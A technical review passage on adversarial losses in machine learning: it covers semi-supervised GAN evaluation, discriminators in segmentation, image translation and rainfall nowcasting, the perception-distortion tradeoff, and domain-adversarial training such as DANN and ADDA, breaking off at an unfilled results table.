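In *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms*, Oliver, Odena and colleagues (2018) suspected that many papers had compared carefully tuned new methods with poorly tuned baselines. To measure how much unlabelled images helped, they gave every method the same residual network and 1,000 trials to find good settings, and gave the same number of trials to a baseline that used only the labelled images.

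With 4,000 CIFAR-10 labels, the baseline's error was 20.3%. The best semi-supervised method, virtual adversarial training with an entropy term, reached 13.1%, and Mean Teacher reached 15.9%. These gains are real but smaller than those reported earlier. The Π-model, a simpler consistency method, reduced error from 34.9% to 12.4% in its developers' tests, but only from 20.3% to 16.4% in the new comparison. A larger, heavily regularised network reached 13.4% without any unlabelled images.

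Pretraining on another labelled dataset worked even better. A network that first learned to classify small ImageNet pictures and then trained on the 4,000 CIFAR-10 labels had an error of 12.1%. Removing the 252 ImageNet classes that resembled CIFAR-10's raised the error only to 12.9%. The same approach failed on house numbers, which look little like ImageNet photographs.

Oliver and colleagues then tested the methods on unlabelled images that included classes outside the labelled set. The classifier had to recognise six kinds of animal from 400 labelled images of each, and the unlabelled images came from four classes, some or all of which could be vehicles. As the number of vehicle classes rose, the semi-supervised methods got worse, and some had a higher error than the baseline trained without unlabelled images. The team did not retune the methods for this test, and retuning might have reduced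 the harm.

They also pointed out that researchers often tune their methods on thousands of labelled validation images, which nobody with a real shortage of labels would have. They calculated that estimating an error rate to within 1 percentage point with 95% confidence takes nearly 20,000 images, and the error rates of many of the methods differ by about 1 point.

This study included no GANs, but the criticism applies to them too. Salimans and colleagues' result tables do not include their network trained on labels alone. The closest substitute is Tarvainen and Valpola's baseline, a broadly similar network trained on labels alone, with shifts and flips of the images. The table compares its test errors, in per cent, with those of the 2016 GAN.

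| Dataset | Labels | Labels only | Feature matching, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 500 | 16.88 | 18.44 |
| SVHN | 1,000 | 12.32 | 8.11 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 46.43 | 21.83 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2,000 | 33.94 | 19.61 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,000 | 20.66 | 18.63 |

On CIFAR-10, the GAN's advantage was very large with 1,000 labels and small with 4,000. With 1,000 labels, it matched Mean Teacher's 21.6% error rate even though it wasn't trained on altered images. On SVHN with 500 labels, it did slightly worse than the baseline, though its results varied by almost 5 points between runs. The networks and their tuning differed, so these comparisons are approximate.

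Mismatched images should also harm the GAN's classifier. The second term of the GAN's loss rewards the classifier for putting every unlabelled image in one of the real classes. If the unlabelled animal images include a truck, this term pushes the classifier to label it as an animal.

### Semi-supervised GANs in 2025 and 2026

Recent work on image classification mostly starts from FixMatch or its relatives. *FATE* (2025), a method for extremely few labels, divides the field roughly into consistency methods and pseudo-labelling, with no category for GANs. *Generalized Distribution-Free Semi-Supervised Learning with Risk Rewrite* (2026) uses FixMatch, published six years earlier, as its representative recent baseline. *SemAlign* (2026) builds on FixMatch for classifiers that must work on new kinds of images, because FixMatch does better there than other semi-supervised methods.

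Some researchers are still developing GANs for learning from few labels. Hu, Zeng and Tian (2025), in *Applications and Effect Evaluation of Generative Adversarial Networks in Semi-Supervised Learning*, train a generator, a discriminator and a classifier together, as Triple GAN does. *SPARSE Data, Rich Results* (2025) takes a similar approach, but criticises Triple GAN and related methods for lacking an effective way to combine what they learn from labelled and unlabelled images. In segmentation, *Accuracy Improvement of Semi-Supervised Segmentation Using Supervised ClassMix and Sup-Unsup Feature Discriminator* (2026) uses a discriminator to bring the features of labelled and unlabelled images closer together.

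GANs may be more useful where nobody knows how to distort the data safely. In *ScarceGAN*, Chakrabarty, Talwadker and Mukherjee (2025; first accepted for a conference in 2021) looked for online players whose gaming had become risky. Such players are extremely rare, and few of them are labelled. They divided ordinary players into dormant, normal and heavy classes, and added an "unknown" class for players who were clearly not risky but fitted none of the three. The method found more than 85% of the risky players, an improvement of about 60% over a plain semi-supervised GAN.

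A photograph of a cat still shows a cat after it is flipped or cropped, but there is no obvious equivalent for a record of someone's playing habits over several weeks. Unlike FixMatch, a generator doesn't depend on such changes. However, the paper's main comparisons are with other GANs, and virtual adversarial training doesn't need hand-designed distortions either, so a GAN may not be the best choice even for this kind of data.

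## When does a discriminator improve predicted images, label maps and forecasts?

A classifier outputs one label per image, but many predictors output a whole picture, such as a label for every pixel of a street scene or a map of rainfall half an hour ahead. A discriminator can compare these predictions with the true answers. Adversarial terms of this kind have made predicted images and forecasts much more realistic, but they have improved accuracy only modestly and have sometimes reduced it.

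### Joint errors and the combined loss

A segmenter usually trains on cross-entropy, which for each pixel is minus the logarithm of the probability the segmenter gives to the correct label. Suppose an animal covers two pixels of a blurry photograph and is equally likely to be a cow or a horse. One segmenter gives "cow" a probability of 0.51 in both pixels. Another gives it 0.51 in one pixel and 0.49 in the other, so its label map shows half a cow and half a horse. Averaged over the two possible truths, both segmenters have the same loss, $-\log 0.51 - \log 0.49 \approx 1.39$. Cross-entropy treats each pixel separately, so it can't favour the map with a single animal. A discriminator that receives both pixels can learn that true maps never mix the two animals.

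Luc, Couprie and colleagues (2016), in *Semantic Segmentation using Adversarial Networks*, brought this idea to segmentation. Their segmenter $s$ minimises a supervised loss plus a weighted adversarial term:

$$\sum_n \Big[\ell_{ce}(s(x_n), y_n) - \lambda \log a(x_n, s(x_n))\Big]$$

Here $x_n$ is a photograph, $y_n$ is its true label map, and $a(x, y)$ is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that $y$ is the true map for $x$. The cross-entropy $\ell_{ce}$ pushes the prediction towards the photograph's true map, while the adversarial term rewards a map that the discriminator rates as true. The discriminator isn't needed after training, so it adds no time to prediction.

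True label maps contain only zeros and ones, whereas a segmenter outputs probabilities in between, so a discriminator could separate the two on this basis alone and give no useful signal about shapes. Luc and colleagues tried softening the true maps and giving the discriminator the photograph multiplied by the label map. Neither did clearly better than using the plain maps, and even with the plain maps the discriminator did not perfectly separate true from predicted. Training was less stable when they pretrained the discriminator, and most stable when they alternated between 500 updates of each network.

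### Segmentation results

The usual score for a label map is the intersection over union (IoU). For each class, it is the area that both the prediction and the truth assign to the class, divided by the area that either assigns to it. The table gives the average over classes, in per cent. The results on Stanford Background and the PASCAL VOC test set are from Luc and colleagues. The others are from *Adversarial Learning for Semi-Supervised Semantic Segmentation* (Hung, Tsai and colleagues, 2018).

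| Dataset | Share of labels used | Cross-entropy only | With adversarial term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Background | All | 51.3 | 54.3 |
| PASCAL VOC, test | All | 73.1 | 73.3 |
| PASCAL VOC, validation | 1/8 | 66.0 | 67.6 |
| PASCAL VOC, validation | 1/4 | 68.3 | 71.0 |
| PASCAL VOC, validation | 1/2 | 69.8 | 72.6 |
| PASCAL VOC, validation | All | 73.6 | 74.9 |
| Cityscapes | 1/8 | 55.5 | 57.1 |
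| Cityscapes | 1/4 | 59.9 | 61.8 |
| Cityscapes | 1/2 | 64.1 | 64.6 |

On Stanford Background, which has only 573 training photographs, the adversarial term reduced overfitting and improved the test score. On PASCAL VOC, with over 10,000 training images, Luc and colleagues gained only 0.2 points. They suggested that the larger dataset left less overfitting to correct, and that the segmenter was stronger to begin with. Hung and colleagues gained 1.6 points on PASCAL VOC with an eighth of the labels, 2.8 with half and 1.3 with all of them, so their gains didn't shrink steadily as the number of labels grew.

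Hung and colleagues used a discriminator that scores every pixel separately, though each score depends on the surrounding region. When they replaced it with one that gives a single score for the whole map, the IoU after training with all labels fell from 74.9 to 74.0. The discriminator's weight $\lambda$ mattered more. Raising it from 0 to 0.01 increased the IoU from 73.6 to 74.9, but the IoU was only 74.1 at 0.04 and 73.0 at 0.05, which is worse than without a discriminator. They compared these weights on the same validation images they used for their main results, so the gain at the best weight is probably slightly exaggerated.

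### Label maps for unlabelled photographs

Drawing label maps by hand is slow, so both the 2018 method and an earlier one also learn from unlabelled photographs. Hung and colleagues kept the segmenter's own label for a pixel as a training target if the discriminator's score there was above 0.2. On Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, this selected 31% of pixels, and the segmenter's labels were right for 99.9% of them, compared with 92.7% of all pixels. With an eighth of the PASCAL VOC labels, training on the selected pixels raised the IoU from 67.6 to 69.5.

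The same selection without an adversarial term scored 65.7, slightly below the baseline of 66.0. Hung and colleagues argued that the discriminator's scores mean little unless the segmenter has trained against it. They also gave the adversarial term a tenth of its usual weight on unlabelled photographs, where there is no true map to correct the prediction and the term can push it towards a typical label map instead of the right one.

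Koziński, Simon and Jurie (2017), in *An Adversarial Regularisation for Semi-Supervised Training of Structured Output Neural Networks*, instead trained the discriminator to tell a segmenter's predictions for labelled images from its predictions for unlabelled ones. A segmenter usually does better on the labelled images it trains on than on other images, so the adversarial term pushes its predictions for unlabelled images to resemble those for labelled ones. They applied the term only to unlabelled images, because the segmenter could otherwise make the two sets of predictions more alike by getting worse on the labelled images.

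Koziński and colleagues tested this on CamVid, which has 367 training images from a car's camera. With labels for half of the images, the method almost matched the 49.3% IoU of a segmenter trained on all the labels. With an eighth of the labels, it reached 43.0%, compared with 40.0% for the best of six settings of weight decay, a standard regulariser that keeps a network's weights small. The adversarial term therefore did more than ordinary regularisation, but it also used the unlabelled images. The researchers described these as initial experiments, and they covered only one small dataset and one network.

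### The same loss in two directions

Isola, Zhu and colleagues tested the combined loss on a wide range of tasks in *Image-to-Image Translation with Conditional Adversarial Networks* (2016). Their method, pix2pix, learns from matching pairs to turn one kind of image into another, such as a sketch into a photograph. The supervised part of the loss is the L1 loss, the average absolute difference between predicted and true pixels. The discriminator receives both the input and the output. It judges only patches of 70 × 70 pixels, because the L1 loss already gets the large-scale layout roughly right.

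Isola and colleagues trained pix2pix on Cityscapes to turn label maps into photographs and photographs into label maps. They scored each generated photograph by running an existing segmenter on it and comparing the result with the original label map. Real photographs score 80% for pixel accuracy and 21% for IoU on this test.

| Training loss | Labels to photo: pixel accuracy | Labels to photo: IoU | Photo to labels: pixel accuracy | Photo to labels: IoU |
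|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 only | 42% | 11% | 86% | 35% |
| Adversarial only | 57% | 16% | 74% | 22% |
| L1 and adversarial | 66% | 17% | 83% | 29% |

The adversarial term greatly improved predicted photographs but made predicted label maps worse. These label maps looked sharp and convincing at a glance, but contained many small objects that weren't in the scene. Isola and colleagues attributed the difference to ambiguity. A label map doesn't determine the colour of a car or the texture of a wall, so the L1 loss produces a grey, blurred compromise. A photograph mostly does determine its label map, so a discriminator can add little.

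This result may not contradict the gains in segmentation, because the experiments differed. Isola and colleagues treated label maps as coloured pictures and used the L1 loss, whereas the dedicated segmenters used cross-entropy. The relative weight of the adversarial term also differed, and Hung and colleagues had found that changing this weight alone can make the term worsen results instead of improving them.

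### What realism costs

Suppose a target is equally likely to be −1 or +1, whatever the input. A predictor that minimises squared error outputs 0, and its squared error is always 1. But 0 never occurs in the data, so a discriminator can reject it every time. To match the data, a predictor has to output −1 half the time and +1 half the time. It is then right in half of all cases and wrong by 2 in the other half, where its squared error is 4. Its average squared error is therefore 2, twice that of the predictor that outputs 0.

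The combined loss can also be lowest for outputs between the mean, $0$, and the data values, $\pm 1$. If the predictor outputs $-c$ or $+c$ at random, its average squared error is $1 + c^2$, and the Wasserstein distance between its outputs and the data is $1 - c$. Minimising $1 + c^2 + \lambda(1 - c)$ gives $c = \lambda/2$ for $\lambda$ up to $2$.

| Weight $\lambda$ | Outputs | Squared error | Distance from the data |
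|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | ±0.25 | 1.06 | 0.75 |
| 1 | ±0.5 | 1.25 | 0.5 |
| 2 | ±1 | 2 | 0 |

Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, analysed this conflict for image restoration in general. If $X$ is the true image and $\hat X$ is the output computed from a degraded version $Y$, they define

$$P(D) = \min_{\mathbb{E}[\Delta(X,\hat X)]\,\le\,D} d(p_X, p_{\hat X})$$

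where $\Delta$ is any measure of error and $d$ is a divergence between the distributions of real and restored images. $P(D)$ is thus the best realism available to any method whose average error is at most $D$. They proved that $P$ never increases with $D$, and that it is convex for most common divergences. The former follows directly from the definition, since a looser limit on error never rules out a method. Convexity means that the exchange is steepest at the extremes. In the table, the first 0.06 of extra error reduces the distance by a quarter, while the final quarter costs far more.

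Changing the error measure doesn't reliably remove the conflict. With absolute error, every output between −1 and +1 has an average error of 1 in the example, so guessing at random does no worse than any other prediction. But if +1 has a probability of 0.6, always predicting +1 is best, with an average error of 0.8, while a predictor that matches the data has an error of 0.96. Blau and Michaeli proved that whenever a single method both minimises the error and matches the distribution of real images, an arbitrarily small change in the data can make the method with the lowest error stop matching that distribution.

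Perfect realism is always possible with at most twice the minimum squared error. Drawing at random from the images that are possible given the input, in proportion to their probability, gives exactly twice the minimum, and in some problems another method achieves perfect realism with less error. When Blau and Michaeli compared 16 methods for enlarging photographs, none combined the lowest error with the greatest realism. The most realistic ones had a root-mean-square error nearly $\sqrt 2$ times the lowest, which corresponds to nearly twice the squared error. *An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory* (2026) covers the extension of this work to compression, where a limit on the number of bits adds a third constraint.

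The theorem concerns the best possible predictors, and a network trained on a few hundred images is usually far from them. Such a network can improve in both accuracy and realism, which may be what happened on Stanford Background. Accuracy and realism also stop conflicting when the input fully determines the answer, since the true answer is then the best output by both measures. In that case, if an adversarial term reduces accuracy, the cause must be imperfect training, which is plausible because discriminators are unstable.

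### Tumours that appear and disappear

Realism is dangerous when people use a predicted image as evidence, because the divergence in $P(D)$ compares only the distributions of real and restored images. The restored images can match the real distribution perfectly even if each one is paired with the wrong patient.

In *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018) demonstrated this with brain scans. They translated one type of magnetic resonance image, FLAIR, into another, T1, using synthetic scans available in both types. One of their methods, CycleGAN, doesn't need matching pairs. It trains one network to translate scans into the other type and a second to translate them back, and penalises differences between the original scan and the one translated back. A discriminator compares the translated scans with T1 scans from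 the dataset.

Cohen and colleagues trained models to translate FLAIR brain scans into T1 scans. Half of the FLAIR training scans showed tumours, and they varied the share of tumours among the T1 training scans from 0% to 100% in eleven steps, training a new model each time. A CycleGAN whose T1 training scans were all healthy removed tumours from the scans of patients who had them, while one whose T1 training scans all showed tumours added them to scans of healthy brains. As the share of tumours in the T1 training set rose, a separate classifier labelled more of the translated scans as showing tumours. That classifier was only 80% accurate, but the changes were also visible in the images.

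The round-trip penalty didn't prevent this, because a network can hide the information it needs for the return journey in details that people don't notice. The classifier's results were more stable when the discriminator received both scans of a matching pair, though tumours still grew or shrank with the training mix. The plain L1 loss had the least bias, and failed mainly when the model had to translate a tumour after training on images without any. Cohen and colleagues advised against giving such translated images to doctors for diagnosis, but didn't object to using them as extra training data for other networks.

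### Rainfall forecasts

In short-range rainfall forecasting, or nowcasting, people do want realistic samples. Radar shows where rain is falling now, but several quite different patterns may follow over the next 90 minutes. A network that minimises the error at each location blurs these patterns into light rain over a wide area.

The usual measure of accuracy is the critical success index (CSI), which *AlignPre* (2026) defines as

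$$CSI = \frac{H}{H + M + F}$$

where $H$ counts the places where rain above some threshold was correctly forecast, $M$ counts misses and $F$ counts false alarms. For example, a storm will bring 4 mm of rain an hour to one of two towns, with equal probability. A blurred forecast gives 2 mm to both. At a threshold of 2 mm, it always has one hit and one false alarm, so its CSI is 1/2. A sharp forecast that picks a town at random is right half the time. Over two typical storms it has one hit, one miss and one false alarm, so its CSI is 1/3. At a threshold of 4 mm, the sharp forecast still scores 1/3, but the blurred one scores 0 because it never predicts heavy rain.

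Ravuri, Lenc and colleagues (2021), in *Skillful Precipitation Nowcasting using Deep Generative Models of Radar*, built a GAN for this task, known as DGMR. It takes the last 20 minutes of radar images and a noise input, and produces one possible version of the next 90 minutes. A new draw of noise gives another version. Its loss has three parts:

- A spatial discriminator compares single radar images with generated ones, which penalises blur.
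- A temporal discriminator compares sequences, which penalises rain that jumps from place to place.
- A third term compares the average of several generated forecasts with what actually happened, at each location.

With the discriminators alone, DGMR was only about as accurate as assuming that the rain stays where it is. Adding the third term made it accurate, and the −1/+1 example suggests why this needn't make the forecasts less realistic. Suppose the penalty is the squared difference between the truth and the average of $K$ random outputs of −1 or +1. Its expected value is $1 + 1/K$, which is 2 for a single output but close to the minimum of 1 for many. The penalty depends only on the average, so each output can still be fully realistic. The pix2pix networks, by contrast, learned to ignore most of their noise input and gave nearly the same output each time, so their supervised loss applied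 to what was effectively a single output.

Ravuri and colleagues trained DGMR on British radar data from 2016 to 2018 and tested it on data from 2019. Its CSI was significantly better than that of PySTEPS, a widely used system that moves the current rain along estimated winds, and similar to that of two other neural networks. But those networks achieved their scores by blurring their forecasts. At 90 minutes ahead, one network's forecasts had no more detail than radar images with a resolution of 32 km, although the data had a resolution of 1 km. The other network sampled rainfall at each location separately. It did about as well as DGMR at single locations but worse on rainfall over larger areas, where a forecast has to account for errors at neighbouring locations jointly.

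At the Met Office, Britain's national weather service, 56 forecasters ranked unlabelled forecasts from DGMR, PySTEPS and one of the neural networks after seeing what had happened. DGMR was their first choice 88% of the time for medium rain and 89% for heavy rain. This is strong evidence that realistic forecasts are more useful to experts than the similar CSI scores suggest. It doesn't show that a discriminator is the best way to obtain them, because the comparison included no other sharp generative network.

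### Nowcasting in 2025 and 2026

*Latent diffusion models for generative precipitation nowcasting with accurate uncertainty quantification* (2023) still described DGMR as the state of the art in generative nowcasting. Diffusion and flow-matching models have since become the leading methods. *Probabilistic Precipitation Nowcasting with Rectified Flow Transformers* (2026) reviews this change and describes a diffusion model that outperformed GAN-based nowcasting, especially for extreme weather.

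Recent papers use different datasets and baselines, so no model is clearly best. *NowcastDiT* (2026), a diffusion model, improved CSI over the strongest baselines by 8.7% on one radar dataset and 15.1% on another, and by 20% to 31% for heavy rain. *Physics-Guided Flow-Map Matching for Precipitation Nowcasting* (2026) first moves the rain along its current path, then adds random fine detail in four sampling steps. It ranked first on 18 of 24 measures across four datasets.

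The conflict between low error and realism remains. On SEVIR, a standard radar dataset, *RainDiff* (2025) scored 0.550 for SSIM, a measure of structural similarity to the true image, while PhyDNet, an older deterministic network, scored slightly better at 0.561. On LPIPS, which compares images through the features of a trained network and where lower is better, RainDiff scored much better, at 0.207 against 0.406.

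Sharp forecasts don't require a generative model either. *Diffusion-Based Refinement for Kilometer-Scale Probabilistic Precipitation Nowcasting* (2026) reports that exPreCast, a deterministic network, matches the sharpness of generative models and achieved state-of-the-art results on three datasets. But exPreCast gives only one forecast, so it can't express how uncertain the weather is. The paper adds a small diffusion model to represent that uncertainty, and this also recovers some extreme rainfall that exPreCast misses.

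A supervised loss can also reward the right distribution. Some weather models train on the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which is the average absolute error of the samples minus half the average distance between two samples. Lower scores are better. In the −1/+1 example, always predicting 0 gives a CRPS of 1, while random guessing gives $1 - \tfrac{1}{2} = 0.5$, so the score favours the realistic predictor without a discriminator. However, when training applies CRPS to each location separately, it can't detect joint errors, and cross-entropy has the same weakness.

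DGMR is still used as a baseline. *IRENE* (2026) applied the version trained on British radar to Italian data without retraining, and warns that the results measure how well that model transfers to another country rather than how good its design is.

### Does an adversarial term speed up training?

Another argument for adversarial terms is that they speed up supervised training. As a network approaches the minimum of its loss, the gradient shrinks and progress slows. A discriminator could provide an extra gradient at that stage.

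Rout (2019), in *Is Supervised Learning With Adversarial Features Provably Better Than Sole Supervision?*, tried to prove that a discriminator helps supervised training. If the supervised gradient is at most $\lambda M$ near the optimum and the discriminator's is at most $\delta M$, their sum is at most $(\lambda + \delta)M$. Here $\lambda$ is a limit on the slope of the loss, not the weight of the adversarial term. Rout concluded from this bound that the combined loss needs fewer steps, by a factor of $\lambda/(\lambda+\delta)$.

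The conclusion doesn't follow, because an upper limit on the gradient doesn't show how large the gradient is, and a larger step is progress only if it goes in the right direction. The formula also oddly implies that a worse discriminator would speed up training more, since $\delta$ measures how far the discriminator is from its optimum.

Rout (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Adversarial Regularization in Supervised Learning*, gave a more careful analysis. Training counts as finished when the supervised gradient is no larger than $\epsilon$. Without a discriminator, the number of steps is at most proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$. With one, the limit is proportional to

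$$\frac{1}{\epsilon^2 + 2\epsilon\zeta - L^2\delta^2}$$

where $\zeta$ is the smallest gradient that the discriminator provides and $L\delta$ is the largest. The discriminator has to be close enough to its optimum that the last term doesn't cancel the gain, but it must also keep providing a useful gradient until training ends. Rout notes that a discriminator that is too strong or too weak breaks these conditions.

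The conditions also restrict the possible gain. If $\zeta$ and $L\delta$ bound the same gradient, then $L\delta$ is at least $\zeta$, so the denominator is at most $\epsilon^2 + 2\epsilon\zeta - \zeta^2$. This has a maximum of $2\epsilon^2$ at $\zeta = \epsilon$, so the adversarial term can at best halve the bound on training steps. Since both results are upper bounds, a lower one doesn't prove that training takes fewer steps.

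Rout assumes that the supervised and adversarial gradients tend to point in the same direction. In the −1/+1 example they point in opposite directions, because squared error pulls the outputs $\pm c$ towards 0 while the discriminator pushes them towards ±1. The assumption is most plausible when the input determines the answer, but a discriminator can improve predictions least in that case.

In experiments with small networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the combined loss reached a low training error in no more epochs than the supervised loss. This does not show how well the networks perform on new data. Rout writes that the paper does not explain the generalisation gap, the difference between test and training error, or show whether an adversarial term reduces the number of examples needed. For sufficiently large networks, the combined loss did give a better "relative generalisation error", but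 Rout defines this as the generalisation gap multiplied by the number of training iterations, so faster training lowers it even if the gap stays the same.

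## How does fooling a domain classifier help a predictor on new data?

A discriminator can also compare the features that a predictor computes from two sets of real data. This is useful when the predictor has labelled examples from one distribution, the source domain, but must work on another, the target domain, where it has only unlabelled examples. The two domains might be daylight and night photographs, or reviews of books and of kitchen appliances. A predictor trained only on the source domain may rely on details that the target domain lacks. Training it to produce features that the discriminator cannot tell apart is meant to prevent this. The method has greatly improved target-domain accuracy on some image tasks but made little difference on product reviews.

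### A limit on the target error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound that motivates this approach. Let $h$ be a two-class classifier from a set $\mathcal{H}$, such as all linear classifiers, and let $\epsilon_S(h)$ and $\epsilon_T(h)$ be its error rates in the source and target domains. Leaving out a term for sampling error, the bound is

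$$\epsilon_T(h) \le \epsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(S,T) + \beta$$

The first term is the error on source data, which ordinary training reduces. The second measures how different the domains are, counting only differences that matter to classifiers in $\mathcal{H}$. Any two classifiers in $\mathcal{H}$ disagree at some rate in each domain, and the divergence $d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$ is twice the largest gap between these two rates for any pair. The last term, $\beta$, is the lowest sum of source and target errors that a single classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ can achieve. If it is large, no classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ has low error on both domains, and source labels are a poor guide to the target.

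The proof compares $h$ with the classifier $h^*$ that achieves this lowest sum:

1. In the target domain, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree.
2. In the source domain, they disagree at most as often as their two error rates combined.
3. Moving from source to target raises their rate of disagreement by at most half the divergence.

Adding these up gives the bound. For example, if the source error of $h$ is 5%, half the divergence is 10 percentage points, and $\beta$ is 4%, then the target error is at most 19%.

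Unlabelled data are enough to estimate how different the domains are. Label every source example 0 and every target example 1, train a classifier to separate them, and measure its error $\epsilon$ on equal numbers from each domain. The estimate is

$$\hat{d} = 2(1 - 2\epsilon)$$

A domain classifier that does no better than guessing has an error of $\epsilon = 0.5$, which gives a divergence of 0. An error of 0.1 gives 1.6, and a perfect classifier gives the maximum of 2.

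This estimate can be too low. Training may not find the best domain classifier in $\mathcal{H}$, and even the best one gives only a lower bound on the divergence in the theorem, which involves pairs of classifiers. The domains may therefore still differ when the domain classifier fails, just as a generator may not have learned the data when a GAN discriminator outputs one half.

The bound is also too loose to predict actual error rates. Ben-David and colleagues tested their theory on Amazon reviews, with clothing as the target domain. When the source domain was books or DVDs, the estimated distance alone was well above one half, which is the error rate of random guessing between two classes. But the more distant source domains did lead to higher target errors, as the theory suggests.

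### Reversing the gradient

If the features of a network hide which domain an example came from, the divergence between the domains is small when measured on those features. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, built this into training. Their domain-adversarial neural network (DANN) has three parts. A feature extractor turns an input into a list of numbers, a label predictor assigns a class to those numbers, and a domain classifier estimates which domain they came from. Each training step works as follows:

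1. Draw 64 labelled source images and 64 unlabelled target images, and compute features for all of them.
2. Compute the classification loss $L_y$ on the source images, and the domain classifier's loss $L_d$ on both sets.
3. Change the label predictor to lower $L_y$, and the domain classifier to lower $L_d$.
4. Change the feature extractor to lower $L_y$ and raise $L_d$.

If $\theta_y$, $\theta_d$ and $\theta_f$ are the parameters of the label predictor, domain classifier and feature extractor, and $\mu$ is the step size, the updates in the image experiments were

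$$\theta_y \leftarrow \theta_y - \mu\frac{\partial L_y}{\partial \theta_y}, \qquad \theta_d \leftarrow \theta_d - \mu\frac{\partial L_d}{\partial \theta_d}, \qquad \theta_f \leftarrow \theta_f - \mu\left(\frac{\partial L_y}{\partial \theta_f} - \lambda\frac{\partial L_d}{\partial \theta_f}\right)$$

The minus sign before $\lambda$ makes the training adversarial. With a plus sign, the feature extractor would learn features that make the domains easier for the domain classifier to separate.

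A gradient reversal layer between the feature extractor and the domain classifier produces this sign change. It passes the features forward unchanged but multiplies the gradient by a negative number on the way back. Suppose that night photographs produce low values of some feature, and the domain classifier uses this to recognise them. The ordinary gradient would push the value for night photographs lower, while the reversed gradient pushes it up towards the daylight values. The layer has no parameters, and it lets standard software train all three parts together in a single backward pass.

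Early in training, the domain classifier's gradient is mostly noise, so Ganin and colleagues raised the adversarial weight gradually. With $p$ as the fraction of training completed, they set

$$\lambda_p = \frac{2}{1 + \exp(-10p)} - 1$$

which is 0 at the start, 0.46 after a tenth of training and 0.99 halfway through. After training, only the feature extractor and label predictor are needed.

### How the game differs from a GAN

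Unlike a GAN's generator, the feature extractor takes real images as input instead of noise. Its features take the place of generated samples, and the domain classifier takes the place of the discriminator. The same mathematics applies. *FAST-CAD* (2025), a method for diagnosing strokes fairly across groups of patients, gives the optimal domain classifier's output as $p_S/(p_S+p_T)$, where $p_S$ and $p_T$ are the densities of source and target features. When the classifier is optimal, the adversarial term reduces the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two feature distributions.

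A GAN trains its generator to match fixed real data, whereas training DANN changes both the source and target features, because one network computes both. That network could satisfy the adversarial term alone by giving every image the same features. The classification loss prevents this by requiring features that separate the source classes.

Like the adversary in Schmidhuber's predictability minimisation, the domain classifier acts on internal features, but it predicts the domain instead of part of the code.

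### Digits, traffic signs and product reviews

Ganin and colleagues compared DANN with two other networks, one trained only on source labels and one trained on target labels. The target-trained network shows roughly the accuracy possible when target labels are available. MNIST-M consists of MNIST digits blended into patches of colour photographs. The synthetic numbers came from computer fonts, and the synthetic traffic signs imitated 43 kinds of real sign. The table gives accuracy on the target domain, in per cent.

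| Source → target | Source labels only | DANN | Target labels | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST → MNIST-M | 52.3 | 76.7 | 96.0 | 56% |
| Synthetic numbers → SVHN | 86.7 | 91.1 | 92.2 | 80% |
| SVHN → MNIST | 54.9 | 73.9 | 99.4 | 43% |
| Synthetic signs → real signs | 79.0 | 88.7 | 99.8 | 46% |

(The paper prints 52.9% for the first gap, but its accuracies imply 56%.)

These are large gains for a method that uses no target labels. DANN also beat subspace alignment on all four tasks. Subspace alignment is an older method that aligns the main directions of variation in the two sets of features, and it had an advantage here because the researchers chose its most important setting by accuracy on the target domain.

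Adaptation in the opposite direction, from MNIST to SVHN, failed. Accuracy stayed at about 25% with or without the domain classifier. The house numbers in SVHN vary much more than MNIST digits, so a network trained on them learns features that also work on MNIST. A network trained on MNIST produces clearly separate features for the two datasets, and the adversarial term could not align them in a way that improved accuracy.

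On Office, a collection of product and office photographs, DANN raised accuracy from 64.2% to 73.0% when the labelled images were Amazon product pictures and the test images came from a webcam. As training continued, accuracy on the target fell slightly while accuracy on the source kept rising. This overfitting was much worse without the domain classifier, so the adversarial term acted as a regulariser. The overfitting is also a practical problem, because a developer without target labels can't tell when target accuracy starts to fall.

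For product reviews, the researchers used the error from reverse validation to choose $\lambda$ and other settings. They trained a classifier on source labels, used it to label target reviews, and trained a second classifier on those labels. They then tested the second classifier on held-out source reviews, whose true labels they knew. A low error suggests that the first classifier labelled the target reviews sensibly.

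The reviews covered books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen appliances, which gave twelve source-target pairs. Each pair had 2,000 labelled source reviews and 2,000 unlabelled target reviews. Average accuracy was 76.3% for DANN and 76.1% for the same small network without a domain classifier. DANN did better on nine pairs, usually by half a point or less, and worse on two. A statistical test gave a probability of 0.87 that DANN was the better method, which is weak evidence for its 0.2-point advantage.

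The unlabelled reviews helped much more when they were used to train marginalised stacked denoising autoencoders (mSDA), which learn features by reconstructing reviews from corrupted copies. With mSDA features, the plain network's average accuracy rose to 80.3%, and DANN's to 81.3%. Yet these features made the domains easier to tell apart than the original word counts did. The bound allows this, because better features can lower the source error or $\beta$ even while the divergence grows. So making the domains indistinguishable is only one way to reduce target error, and not always the most effective.

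### Separate encoders for source and target

DANN uses one feature extractor for both domains, though daylight and night photographs may need different processing to produce the same features. Its minimax loss also gives a weak gradient when the domain classifier is too successful, as the original GAN loss does. Tzeng, Saenko and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Discriminative Domain Adaptation*, addressed both problems. Their method, ADDA, has two stages:

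1. Train a source encoder and a classifier on the labelled source images, then freeze both.
2. Copy the source encoder to make a target encoder, and train the copy until a discriminator can't tell its features from the source encoder's.

New target images then go through the target encoder and the original classifier. ADDA is closer to a GAN than DANN is. Its frozen source features act as the real data, and *Learning GANs and Ensembles Using Discrepancy* (2019) describes the target encoder as a generator that starts from target data instead of noise. Because the source features stay fixed, ADDA can use the non-saturating loss. Tzeng and colleagues warn that this loss would cause oscillation if both sets of features changed, since the discriminator could reverse its predictions once the features matched perfectly.

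The table shows accuracy on the target digits, in per cent. USPS is another collection of handwritten digits.

| Source → target | Source labels only | Gradient reversal | ADDA |
|---|---|---|---|
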